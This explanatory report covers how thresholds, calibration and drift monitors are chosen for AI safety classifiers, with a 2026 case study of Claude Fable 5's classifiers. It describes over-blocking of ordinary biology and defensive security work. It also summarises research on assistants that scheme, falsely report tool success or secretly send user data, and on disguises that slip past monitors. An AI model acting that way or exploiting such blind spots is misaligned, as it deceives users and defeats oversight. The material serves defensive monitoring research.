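Points with equal expected cost lie on a straight line with slope $\frac{c_F(1-\pi)}{c_M\pi}$, which equals the likelihood-ratio threshold above. For a given slope, the best classifier lies on the line furthest towards high recall and few false alarms.

Provost and Fawcett plot the ROC curves of all the available classifiers and draw the tightest convex boundary over them, called the ROC convex hull. A classifier whose curve never touches the hull can't be the best choice under any costs or prevalence, so the developer can discard it. The operator keeps the rest and chooses among them once the costs and prevalence become clearer.

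The hull also shows how precisely the operator needs to know the costs. Suppose that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 requests are harmful, and that a missed attack is as bad as 500 to 2,000 false alarms. The slope is then between about 0.5 and 20. If the same classifier and nearly the same threshold are best over that whole range, more precise estimates would make no difference. If the best choice changes within the range, the operator has reason to refine the estimates.

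When the operator can list several possible sets of costs, *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) trains a classifier to minimize the highest total cost among them. An operator who chooses by a standard summary measure still assumes costs without naming them. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that accuracy and the area under the ROC curve amount to averages over particular ranges of costs, which may not match the operator's.

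The hull protects against changes in costs and prevalence only if the ROC curves stay the same, and a new kind of attack changes them. If one classifier is slightly worse on familiar attacks but much better on new ones, a developer using a hull drawn from familiar data could discard it.

### When scores are poor probabilities

Caps and hulls need only the ranking of scores, while the cost-based rule needs accurate probabilities. A common test of accuracy, expected calibration error, groups verdicts into bins $B_m$ by the model's confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

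$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model is 95% confident on every item and right on 80% of them, its error is 15%.

Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The six that could classify users' prompts had average calibration errors of 14.4% to 28.5% on that task. On models' responses, the best of the nine had an error of 11.4%. Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%, which was often too high.

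Calibration also varied with the data. WildGuard's calibration error was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. On prompts written as jailbreaks, that error was 34.9%, even though the model reached an F1 of 92.8%. A single word could also change the probabilities. Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% chance of being safe and a prompt containing only the word "unsafe" an 18.2% chance.

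The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of each verdict by a constant $T$ fitted on labelled data. Values above 1 make the model less confident. Contextual calibration needs no labelled data because it adjusts for the model's verdict on a blank input. Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per model on a single benchmark and applied it to the other benchmarks.

| Guard model | Calibration error on prompts | With temperature scaling | With contextual calibration |
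|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% |

Later results are better, though often on easier tests. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted one temperature to each of six general-purpose models and cut their calibration error by a factor of about three to six. The fitting and test data were different halves of the same pool of benchmarks, so there was little shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports that special fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling cuts calibration error under shift by a factor of two to three. Among the guard models in *Safety Reconstructed*, LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average error, at 8.75%.

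Hu notes that temperature scaling changes neither the ranking of items nor the verdicts, but this is true of the verdicts only if the threshold is 50%. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.91, a request with a raw score of 0.99 is flagged. With a temperature of 2.7, the lowest Hu fitted, its score drops to 0.85 and it passes.

A low average error also doesn't show that a classifier is accurate at very low probabilities. To check that requests given a 0.1% probability of harm are harmful one time in 1,000, a developer would have to label about 10,000 of them to find ten harmful ones. Few developers can do this for every kind of traffic, so it makes sense to choose thresholds from measured error rates and use the cost-based rule as a rough check.

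A default threshold of 0.5 is no safer. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guard models on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, finds that ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 reach their best F1 at thresholds near 0.1.

Correcting the probabilities for a new prevalence can also cause harm that doesn't show up in overall statistics. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a system that decides which lung cancer patients need human review. After the correction, the system sent fewer patients to review, partly because it cleared more of the patients it was supposed to catch.

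The system's set of possible outcomes was supposed to include the true one 90% of the time. The group that mattered made up 22.8% of patients. If every miss fell in that group, the system could meet its target while succeeding for only 56% of the group. If 1 in 10,000 requests is an attack, a classifier could meet a 90% target while missing every attack.

### The weights behind the Gemini probes

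Kramár and colleagues avoided the need for calibrated probabilities by choosing the threshold τ that minimized a weighted average of measured error rates:

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_\tau\ \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\text{error}_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They were chosen on the grounds that real attacks are very rare, that the system should almost never flag ordinary requests, and that an occasional false alarm on a security question is acceptable. The validation data contained no harmless security questions, so the weight of 2 affected the comparison of classifiers on the test data but not the thresholds.

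Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, but changed it because the miss rates were extremely high. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, the original weight makes a missed attack as bad as about 200 false alarms, compared with about 1,000 under the final weights.

| Error rate of the selected probe design | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
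| False alarms, harmless security questions | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Misses, short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Misses, long attacks | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 69.6% | 42.5% |

(The weights also influenced which of the 100 training runs the researchers selected, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.)

In a million ordinary requests with 100 short attacks, the lower threshold from the higher weight adds about 4,900 false alarms and catches eight more attacks, or about 600 false alarms per extra attack caught. That is worthwhile if a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, but not if it is only as bad as 200. If all the attacks are stories, the lower threshold adds about 180 false alarms per extra attack caught, so it is worthwhile at either ratio.

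The weights also changed which classifier ranked best. With a weight of 5 on misses, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall test error. With a weight of 1, it ranked eighth, behind a plain attention probe that missed 92% of long attacks. A ranking based on a single weighted score is therefore of little use to an operator who weights misses differently.

The researchers also tried firm limits on the false positive rate, as in the Neyman–Pearson approach, but found the sudden changes in the score confusing. A classifier just above the limit fails, while a nearly identical one just below it passes. Weights avoid this, but they can let the false positive rate rise further than users will accept. An operator could use weights to compare classifiers and a firm limit to approve the final setting.

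### What a safety margin buys

An invented example shows how a possible shift changes the benefit of a lower threshold. Harmless requests and attacks both have normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, but the mean is 0 for harmless requests and 4 for attacks. A shift lowers the mean for attacks to 3 and leaves the scores of harmless requests unchanged.

| False positive rate | Threshold | Recall before the shift | Recall after the shift |
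|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 82% | 46% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 95% | 75% |

Lowering the threshold raises recall by 13 points before the shift and 29 points after it. In a million requests with 100 attacks, it also adds 9,000 false alarms, which is about 670 per extra attack caught before the shift and 315 after it. An operator who considers one missed attack as bad as 500 false alarms should prefer the higher threshold if no attacks have shifted, and the lower one once about 30% have.

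The lower threshold is partly insurance, in Anscombe's sense. The operator can measure the 9,000 false alarms it adds before release, but the protection depends on a shift that may never happen. Fallback reduces the harm of each false alarm. If it halves that harm, catching one extra attack before the shift does as much harm as 335 false alarms without fallback, and the lower threshold is worthwhile even if no shift happens. Anthropic chose a wide margin of this kind for biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5.

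A larger shift doesn't always justify a larger margin. If the mean score of attacks is $m$, the cost-based rule in this example puts the threshold at

$$t=\frac m2+\frac{\ln 20}{m}$$

where 20 is the required likelihood ratio. The best false positive rate is 0.3% for $m=4$ and 0.6% for $m=3$. It peaks at about 0.7% and then falls, to 0.02% for $m=1$. By then attacks look so much like harmless requests that catching one more costs too many false alarms. With these costs, no shift in the mean would justify a false positive rate of 1%, even though 1% is better than 0.1% after the shift in the table.

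### Expected cost, worst case and regret

A second invented example compares two classifiers with the same false positive rate. Classifier A misses 5% of familiar attacks and 60% of shifted ones. Classifier B misses 10% and 25%. If a share $q$ of attacks has shifted, their miss rates are

$$A:\ 5\%+55\%\cdot q\qquad\qquad B:\ 10\%+15\%\cdot q$$

These are equal at $q$ = 12.5%, and B is better above that. A developer looking only at familiar attacks would choose A, because B misses twice as many of them for the same number of false alarms.

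If an operator can estimate how likely each value of $q$ is, they can choose the classifier with the lower expected cost. Both miss rates rise linearly with $q$, so only the average of $q$ matters. If there is a one in ten chance that half the attacks will shift, and otherwise none will, the average is 5% and A is better.

Without such estimates, the operator can prepare for the worst case by choosing the classifier with the lower maximum miss rate, or can minimize the maximum regret, where regret is the chosen classifier's miss rate minus that of the better classifier for the same $q$. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) argues for regret because it accounts for both the severity and the frequency of errors, while traditional hypothesis testing accounts only for frequency. The results depend on how large a shift the operator considers possible.

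| Largest possible share of shifted attacks | Worst miss rate, A | Worst miss rate, B | Worst regret, A | Worst regret, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 11.5% | 0 | 5 points |
| 20% | 16% | 13% | 3 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 15 points | 5 points |
| 100% | 60% | 25% | 35 points | 5 points |

The two methods give different results when the largest possible share of shifted attacks is 20%. The worst-case method favours B because it compares A and B only at that share. Regret also includes the 5 points that B loses if no attacks have shifted, so it favours A until the largest possible share reaches 25%. An operator who considers every share from zero to the maximum equally likely, and minimizes expected loss, would also switch to B at 25%.

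Expected cost makes the most sense for ordinary changes in traffic, which the operator can estimate from past data. It is less suitable for attackers, because the share of shifted attacks depends partly on which classifier the operator chooses. Switching to the new kind of attack raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 60% under A, but only from 10% to 25% under B. If most attackers learn what works, $q$ will probably rise well above 12.5% under A, making B the better choice.

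The worst-case method needs a limit on false alarms, because a classifier that flags everything has the fewest misses. In their AlphaEvolve search, Kramár and colleagues included false alarms in the worst case by scoring each design on its largest weighted error. The weights were 200 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 40 for false alarms on long prompts and 4 for misses.

*SHIFT-JEV* suggests a simpler precaution for systems that act automatically only when they are confident enough. Developers set one threshold on familiar data and another on data that imitate a shift, then apply the stricter of the two. In its experiments, the second threshold was rarely stricter, so the precaution made little difference. It can help only if the imitated shift resembles the one that later occurs.

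### When a shift reverses the order of scores

A safety margin works only if attacks still tend to score higher than harmless requests. Suppose a new disguise lowers the mean score of attacks in the first example to −1, below the mean for harmless requests. At a false positive rate of 1%, the classifier catches only about 1 disguised attack in 2,300. Catching half of them would require a threshold of −1, which would also flag 84% of harmless requests. At every threshold, the classifier flags a larger share of harmless requests than of disguised attacks.

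If only some attacks use the disguise, overall recall can hide the problem. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks are disguised and the other 80 score as before. The classifier still misses nearly all of the 20 disguised attacks when the false positive rate is raised from 0.1% to 1%, but overall recall rises from about 65% to 76%, which makes the margin seem to be working.

Fallback doesn't help with these attacks, because requests the classifier doesn't flag still go to the most capable model. The operator needs a classifier that ranks the attacks correctly, which usually means training on examples of the disguise or adding a second classifier that makes different mistakes.

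## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and drift after release

An operator can train a classifier on a new way of disguising harmful requests only after noticing that it exists. Two kinds of monitoring help operators notice. An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each request differs from the training data, whether or not the request seems harmful. A stream monitor compares recent traffic as a whole with earlier traffic. Operators may need both, because one strange request in a million barely changes the stream, and the stream can change a lot when familiar requests become more or less common.

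### Harm that the guard model has never seen

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own guard models for *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, because outsiders can't hold data out of a commercial guard model's training. They left seven kinds of bad behaviour by an AI assistant out of their 85,164 labelled training conversations, then tested the models on those behaviours. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. In its scheming set, for example, the assistant's visible reasoning contains a plan to harm the user. In the two tool-use sets, the assistant claims that a failed action succeeded, or secretly does something else, such as sending the user's data to a third party.

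The researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations. A guard model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B then caught 90.8% of familiar harmful conversations, but on average only 31.3% of the unseen kinds. (The paper gives 38.8%, but that average also counts the familiar set.)

Feng and colleagues then added two out-of-distribution detectors. The perplexity detector is a language model trained further on safe conversations only. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and perplexity is high when the model assigned low probability to the actual tokens. The score is the average perplexity over the conversation.

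The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard model's own activations at the last token. From the safe training conversations it computes the mean μ of these activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how they vary. A new conversation with activations $a$ gets the score

$$d(a)=\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

This is the distance from the mean, with each direction measured in units of its normal variation. A deviation of 2 along a direction where safe conversations typically vary by 1 counts as much as a deviation of 20 along one where they vary by 10.

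Distances and guard scores have different scales, so the researchers combined them in a weighted sum:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

They chose the largest λ at which the detectors did not lower recall on familiar harm at the 1% false positive rate. They used no examples of unseen harm to make this choice. The table shows recall for each kind of harm and the average over the seven unseen kinds, which was calculated from the paper's figures.

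| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Steering users into harming themselves | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
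| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| **Average, seven unseen kinds** | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Harmless Swahili conversations flagged | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Using both detectors together raised recall on unseen harm by about 8 points (the paper's own average rose from 38.8% to 45.7%). Almost all of the gain came from harm that the guard model already caught sometimes. The other three kinds of harm still got through nearly every time.

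When an assistant lies about a tool call, most of the tokens are ordinary, so averaging perplexity over the whole conversation dilutes the effect of the few unusual ones. The mean probe had the same weakness on long prompts. The Mahalanobis detector depends on what the guard model has learned to represent. If the guard model doesn't represent a difference that didn't matter in training, an unfamiliar conversation can produce activations similar to those of familiar ones.

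Chance variation in many dimensions can hide a real deviation, as it can when outliers are filtered from training data. If safe activations followed a normal distribution in 3,584 dimensions, a conversation would have to be about 14 standard deviations from the mean in a single direction to have an even chance of exceeding the 1% threshold.

The gain also came from only one of the six versions of the Mahalanobis detector that Feng and colleagues tried, and the other five improved the paper's average by less than 2 points. They compared the versions on the unseen harm itself, which a developer couldn't do. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding both detectors raised the same average only from 33.7% to 35.5%. An operator who needs a false positive rate of 0.1% can't count on any improvement.

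### The price in harmless traffic

The last row of the table shows how often the detectors flag harmless text in an unfamiliar language. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, which was missing from the guard model's training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the system flagged 98.4% when the Mahalanobis detector was added. If 1% of an operator's harmless traffic were in such a language, the detector would add nearly 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

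Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the rate to 7.6% without changing average recall. That is still far above the 1% target, and somebody first has to notice the problem and check that the conversations are harmless. A new language is easy to spot, but a new hobby or profession among the users may not be.

Another addition had a much smaller drawback. The researchers prompted an instruction-following version of Gemma for its certainty that each conversation was acceptable, and added its uncertainty to the guard model's score. Recall on unseen harm rose to 34.0%, and the system flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. This method requires an extra language model run for each conversation, and it did not help the smallest Qwen model they tested.

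In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) go further and drop the guard model. Their detector learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags whatever lies far from them. They report stable results in more than 14 languages after training only on English, which seems to contradict the Swahili result. However, each test takes its harmful prompts from a benchmark and its safe ones from their own English collection, so a detector that flagged every foreign-language prompt would score perfectly on the non-English tests. Fomin's probes had a similar advantage when recognizing the dataset was enough to get the label right. The detector also cut wrongful refusals on one set of harmless prompts by 75%, but an operator would still need to test it on harmless requests in each language the operator's users speak.

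### Ensembles, larger models and more varied data

Disagreement among several guard models may be a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues trained five models and used the highest of their scores. Recall on unseen harm was 29.5%, slightly worse than with one model, because the five made nearly the same mistakes.

Larger guard models usually did better. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, recall on unseen harm was lowest for the two smaller sizes and reached 28.5% with 32 billion parameters. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors reached 29.9%, so the detectors raised recall about as much as a twentyfold increase in size. The larger model still did better on familiar harm (88.6% against 84.2%). Adding both detectors to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model raised recall on unseen harm by less than half a percentage point. The researchers suspect their training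 settings didn't suit a model of that size.

More varied training data helped more than the detectors did. The researchers added six of the seven unseen kinds to the training set and tested on the seventh, repeating this for each kind. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model averaged 51.8% recall, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Part of this gain comes from overlap between the sets, since training on one kind of tool deception helps with the other.

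To separate the effect of variety from that of overlap, Feng and colleagues compared each model trained on six kinds of harm with a group of six models trained on one kind each. They counted a conversation as caught by the group if any of its models flagged it. The single model did much better on scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool use (41% against 24%), but about the same or worse on most other kinds. They conclude that variety alone is not a reliable remedy. The comparison slightly favors the group, though, because six models that each flag 1% of harmless conversations can together flag up to 6%. A developer who can collect examples of more kinds of harm should probably do that before adding detectors.

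### Watching the stream of scores

A stream monitor needs no labels, so it can run continuously. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one that watches only the classifier's scores. It keeps the most recent $w$ scores and computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D_w=\sup_x\big|\hat F_w(x)-\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)\big|$$

where $\hat F_w(x)$ is the share of recent scores at or below $x$ and $\hat F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the same share in an earlier reference sample. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 70% of recent ones are, the statistic is at least 0.25.

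The monitor recomputes the statistic after each request, and these repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Leong therefore ran the monitor on 50 streams without shift, recorded the highest value in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these values.

The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, but Leong counts 86.8% of the runs as successful, excluding those where the alarm came before the shift or where the monitor also raised an alarm on a matching stream without a shift. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came on average about 40 requests after the shift began.

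This was an easy test, because the traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. It also measured whether the classifier's scores changed, not whether the classifier got worse. The monitor would raise an alarm if the classifier correctly gave every new attack a high score, but not if the classifier missed every attack by giving them the same low scores as harmless requests.

Real attacks are also too rare to change the overall distribution much. In a simulation, the monitor needed at least 20% of the traffic to shift before it raised an alarm in 80% of runs. A cumulative-sum monitor, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% of the traffic to shift but took about 930 requests to raise an alarm. If attacks are 1 in 10,000 requests, a hundredfold increase brings them only to 1%. These monitors therefore mostly detect changes in harmless traffic, which still matter because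 they can cause false alarms.

Counting flags over a longer period makes more sense for rare attacks. If the flagged share of traffic rises from 0.11% to 0.21%, as in the earlier base-rate example, a window of 100 requests will usually contain no flags at either rate. Over 10,000 requests, the expected number rises from 11 to 21, and that increase is about three times the usual random variation.

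The monitor itself also raised a false alarm in 2.0% to 9.5% of the 500-request streams without a shift, depending on the classifier. At a million requests a day, similar rates would mean roughly 40 to 190 false alarms daily. A more realistic mixture of harmless traffic, including creative writing and code, raised the rate for one classifier from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the alarm threshold on that mixture lowered it to 2.6%. A larger reference sample improved detection in a test where 30% of the traffic gradually shifted. The monitor detected 4 of 10 shifts with 100 reference scores and all 10 with 500.

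Leong also monitored embeddings, the lists of numbers a classifier uses to represent each text, and detected the shift in all 120 runs. In principle, this method can detect attacks that score like harmless requests if their embeddings differ, but the test again used abrupt shifts to mostly harmful prompts.

### Recalibrating without new labels

Leong's system responds to an alarm by adjusting how cautious the classifier is, using a method called conformal prediction. For each request, the method produces a set of plausible labels. It includes a label $y$ when

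$$1-\hat p(y\mid x)\le\hat q$$

where $\hat p$ is the classifier's probability and the operator sets $\hat q$ so that the correct label passes for about 90% of a labelled calibration sample. If the set contains both labels or neither, the system abstains. As long as new traffic resembles the sample, the set contains the correct label about 90% of the time. This share is called coverage.

After a shift, the calibration sample no longer represents the traffic. The weighted version of the method gives each calibration example a weight equal to the density ratio, which is how much more common such examples have become:

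$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

This ratio is unknown, so Leong estimated it by training a logistic regression to distinguish old embeddings from new ones. With equal numbers of each, an example with a predicted 75% chance of being new gets a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3.

For three of the four classifiers, this step failed without any warning. Each embedding had between 768 and 4,096 numbers, while the regression had only a few hundred examples. With more dimensions than examples, a linear boundary can separate almost any two groups. The regression therefore gave every calibration example a probability of nearly 1 of being old, which made its ratio close to zero. Leong's program limits weights to between 0.1 and 10, so all 300 examples got the same weight of 0.1, which has almost the same effect as not weighting them.

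The effective sample size, a common check for bad weights, was at its maximum because the weights were all equal. A better check is to split old data at random and see whether the regression can tell the halves apart. For one classifier, the regression got 94% of its training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones.

Leong fixed the step for two classifiers by first reducing the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they varied most. After the traffic changed to public jailbreak prompts, this reduction raised coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 directions, the step failed again for both.

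These figures don't show that the classifiers became useful again. A system that always outputs both labels has 100% coverage but never distinguishes harmful inputs from harmless ones, and Leong did not measure how often the repaired systems abstained. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, which also violates the method's assumption that only the inputs have changed. Leong tested the repair only on this kind of shift.

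### When the protected model changes

A probe can fail even if users' requests stay the same, because an update to the protected model changes the activations the probe reads. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates. They trained a logistic regression to recognize toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, then added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. The area under the ROC curve fell from 0.85 to 0.50. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and 72% of its errors had confidence above 80%. An operator who watched only average confidence could easily have missed the failure.

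The paper describes the noise as a change of about one degree in the direction of the embedding, but it was much larger. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, so its total length was

$$0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx0.60$$

Each embedding had a length of 1, and random noise is nearly at right angles to it. Adding the noise rotates the embedding by about 31 degrees. Noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0006 per coordinate would rotate it by one degree.

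Sahoo and colleagues also report a similar collapse after moving all embeddings by the same amount in the same direction. This result is hard to explain, because such a shift changes every score of a linear classifier by nearly the same amount, which should leave the ranking, and therefore the area under the curve, almost unchanged. The experiment shows that confidence is a poor warning signal, but it gives little evidence of how much damage a real update does.

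Studies of real updates show more mixed results. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can make an existing probe much worse, and that retraining the probe on the new activations recovers most of the loss. Fine-tuning for privacy did the most damage to probes that detect private information. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning rotated the models' activations by only about one degree. The study excluded those models because such a small change couldn't test whether a probe survives.

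Developers may also be able to build probes that lose less accuracy when the model is updated. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each text by its angles to a fixed set of example texts instead of by its raw activations. Probes moved to another model with this method kept on average at least 85% of their advantage over chance. At 85%, a probe with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 would fall to about 0.84. The method sometimes fails, so it doesn't replace a labelled test after each update.

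### Monitors for particular harms

*DriftGuard* compares a monitor of overall language with several aimed at harm. The first measures how often short character sequences occur. The others track attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, how much toxicity it predicts, and how many toxic comments it misses. An alarm from any one of them triggers retraining.

On online comments from a later period, the overall monitor read 0.08, far below its alarm level of 0.30. But the share of comments attacking someone's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier had risen by 1.2 points. The monitors tracking these two shares, which depend on human labels, raised alarms, while the monitors that needed no labels raised no alarms. On a second dataset with a larger shift, the uncertainty and predicted toxicity monitors,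 which need no labels, did raise alarms, so monitoring without labels may be enough for large shifts but not for subtle ones.

*DriftGuard* then retrains the classifier on 800 recent labelled examples, mostly ones the classifier is likely to get wrong, such as toxic comments with low scores, harmless comments with high scores and comments close to the threshold. On the later comments, recall rose modestly, from 84.5% to 87.8%, and judging by the paper's figures, the false positive rate stayed at about 21%.

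On the second dataset, recall rose from 71.1% to 85.2%, but the implied false positive rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%. The retrained classifier's threshold was chosen on the new data to reach 85% recall, while the original classifier's threshold was left unchanged. Changing the threshold alone might have produced much of the gain in recall.

### Predicting a guard model's errors

Privacy rules can prevent an operator from reading user traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trained models on public data to predict whether a guard model's verdict is right, then tested them on datasets that were not used in training. The strongest approach gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 an instruction and ten labelled examples. It correctly judged up to 84% of the verdicts from Granite Guardian, which was itself right 58% of the time.

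A guard has only two possible verdicts, however, so predicting that one is wrong is the same as giving the other. An operator who is allowed to run GPT-5.4 on the traffic could use its judgment directly and get a guard with 84% accuracy. A cheaper error predictor that ranks verdicts by how doubtful they are is more useful. With the best rankings, an operator can accept 37.5% to 52% of a guard's verdicts, of which 15% are wrong, compared with 33% to 44% of all verdicts.

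Even 15% is too high for automatic decisions about most traffic, but the ranking can help decide which requests to send to a second classifier. The predictors' probabilities are not accurate enough to estimate how well a guard is doing overall, because even the best predictor had an average calibration error of about 21 points on unfamiliar data.

### After an alarm

An alarm shows only that something has changed, so the operator usually labels recent traffic next. Requests the classifier flagged are easy to pull for labeling, but the attacks it missed are hard to find. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack and the classifier catches 90%, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests has only about a 1% chance of containing a missed attack. Reviewers will find more of them among requests that score just below the threshold, that an out-of-distribution detector rates as unfamiliar, or for which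 an error predictor rates the classifier's verdict as doubtful. They should also label a random sample, because requests selected in these ways don't show how common a problem is across all traffic.

| What the labels show | Response |
|---|---|
| New harmless traffic causes false alarms, but attacks still score higher | Reset the threshold on recent harmless traffic, or add that traffic to the training data |
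| Familiar attacks have become more common | Lower the threshold if the extra false alarms are worth it |
| Attacks and harmless requests now have similar scores | Retrain on labelled examples of both |
| The verdicts no longer match the policy | Relabel the data and retrain |
| A probe became worse after a model update | Retrain the probe on the new activations |

Some systems automate part of this. *WATCH* adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful changes. It then identifies whether the meaning of the labels has changed or the inputs are too unfamiliar to adapt to. Sandoval and Topcu connect their layer for correcting a classifier's verdicts to a cycle of audits and repairs, but they tested the whole cycle on only one dataset, with drift they added themselves.

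During retraining, the operator can reduce the risk by sending unfamiliar requests to a less capable model, even when their harm scores are low. This fallback may stop some attacks that no acceptable threshold on those scores would catch. But in the Swahili test, it would have given nearly every Swahili speaker a weaker model until someone added the 20 examples. Operators should therefore review the harmless traffic it would affect before using fallback this way.

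## How Anthropic retuned the Claude Fable 5 classifiers in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that it had deliberately set to flag many harmless requests. Over the following months, it retrained them, changed what they should block, and explained much of this publicly. Outsiders can therefore follow its attempts to reduce false alarms without letting more attacks through, although they can see the false alarms much better than the missed attacks.

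### The launch setting

Anthropic offered one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted organizations that defend software and infrastructure. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

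In its launch announcement, Anthropic argued that attackers would try hard to get past the safeguards because the model could give them help they couldn't find elsewhere. Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly, and it later explained that building a more precise biology classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer confident that this was enough, so it sent nearly all biology questions to the weaker model.

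The cyber classifiers were more selective. After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories they were trained to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow in principle, but block a large share as a safety margin |
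| Benign | Debugging, patching, responding to incidents | Allow |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives another reason for a wide margin. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifier already blocks a lot of harmless work, a minor jailbreak may unlock some of that work but nothing dangerous. A wide margin protects against tricks that lower a request's score slightly, but not against disguises that make a harmful request score lower than harmless ones.

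Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

### What users objected to

Security workers were among the first to complain. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* describes a researcher at the training organization SANS whose requests for help with ordinary defensive work, including incident response and basic forensics, fell back to Opus 4.8. Box also noted that security teams are not representative of all users. An average fallback rate of 5% could include writers who never see a fallback and security analysts who see one every day.

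*What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects to counting sessions at all. A session can be one question or an agent's run of hundreds of steps over several hours, and the classifier can interrupt at any step. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a run of 300 steps would have a 26% chance of at least one. Anthropic promoted Fable 5 especially for long, complex tasks.

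People joked about the biology block. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes one observer saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made", and mentions reports that harmless requests stopped sessions partway through a task. Anthropic may also have lost business because of these interruptions. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

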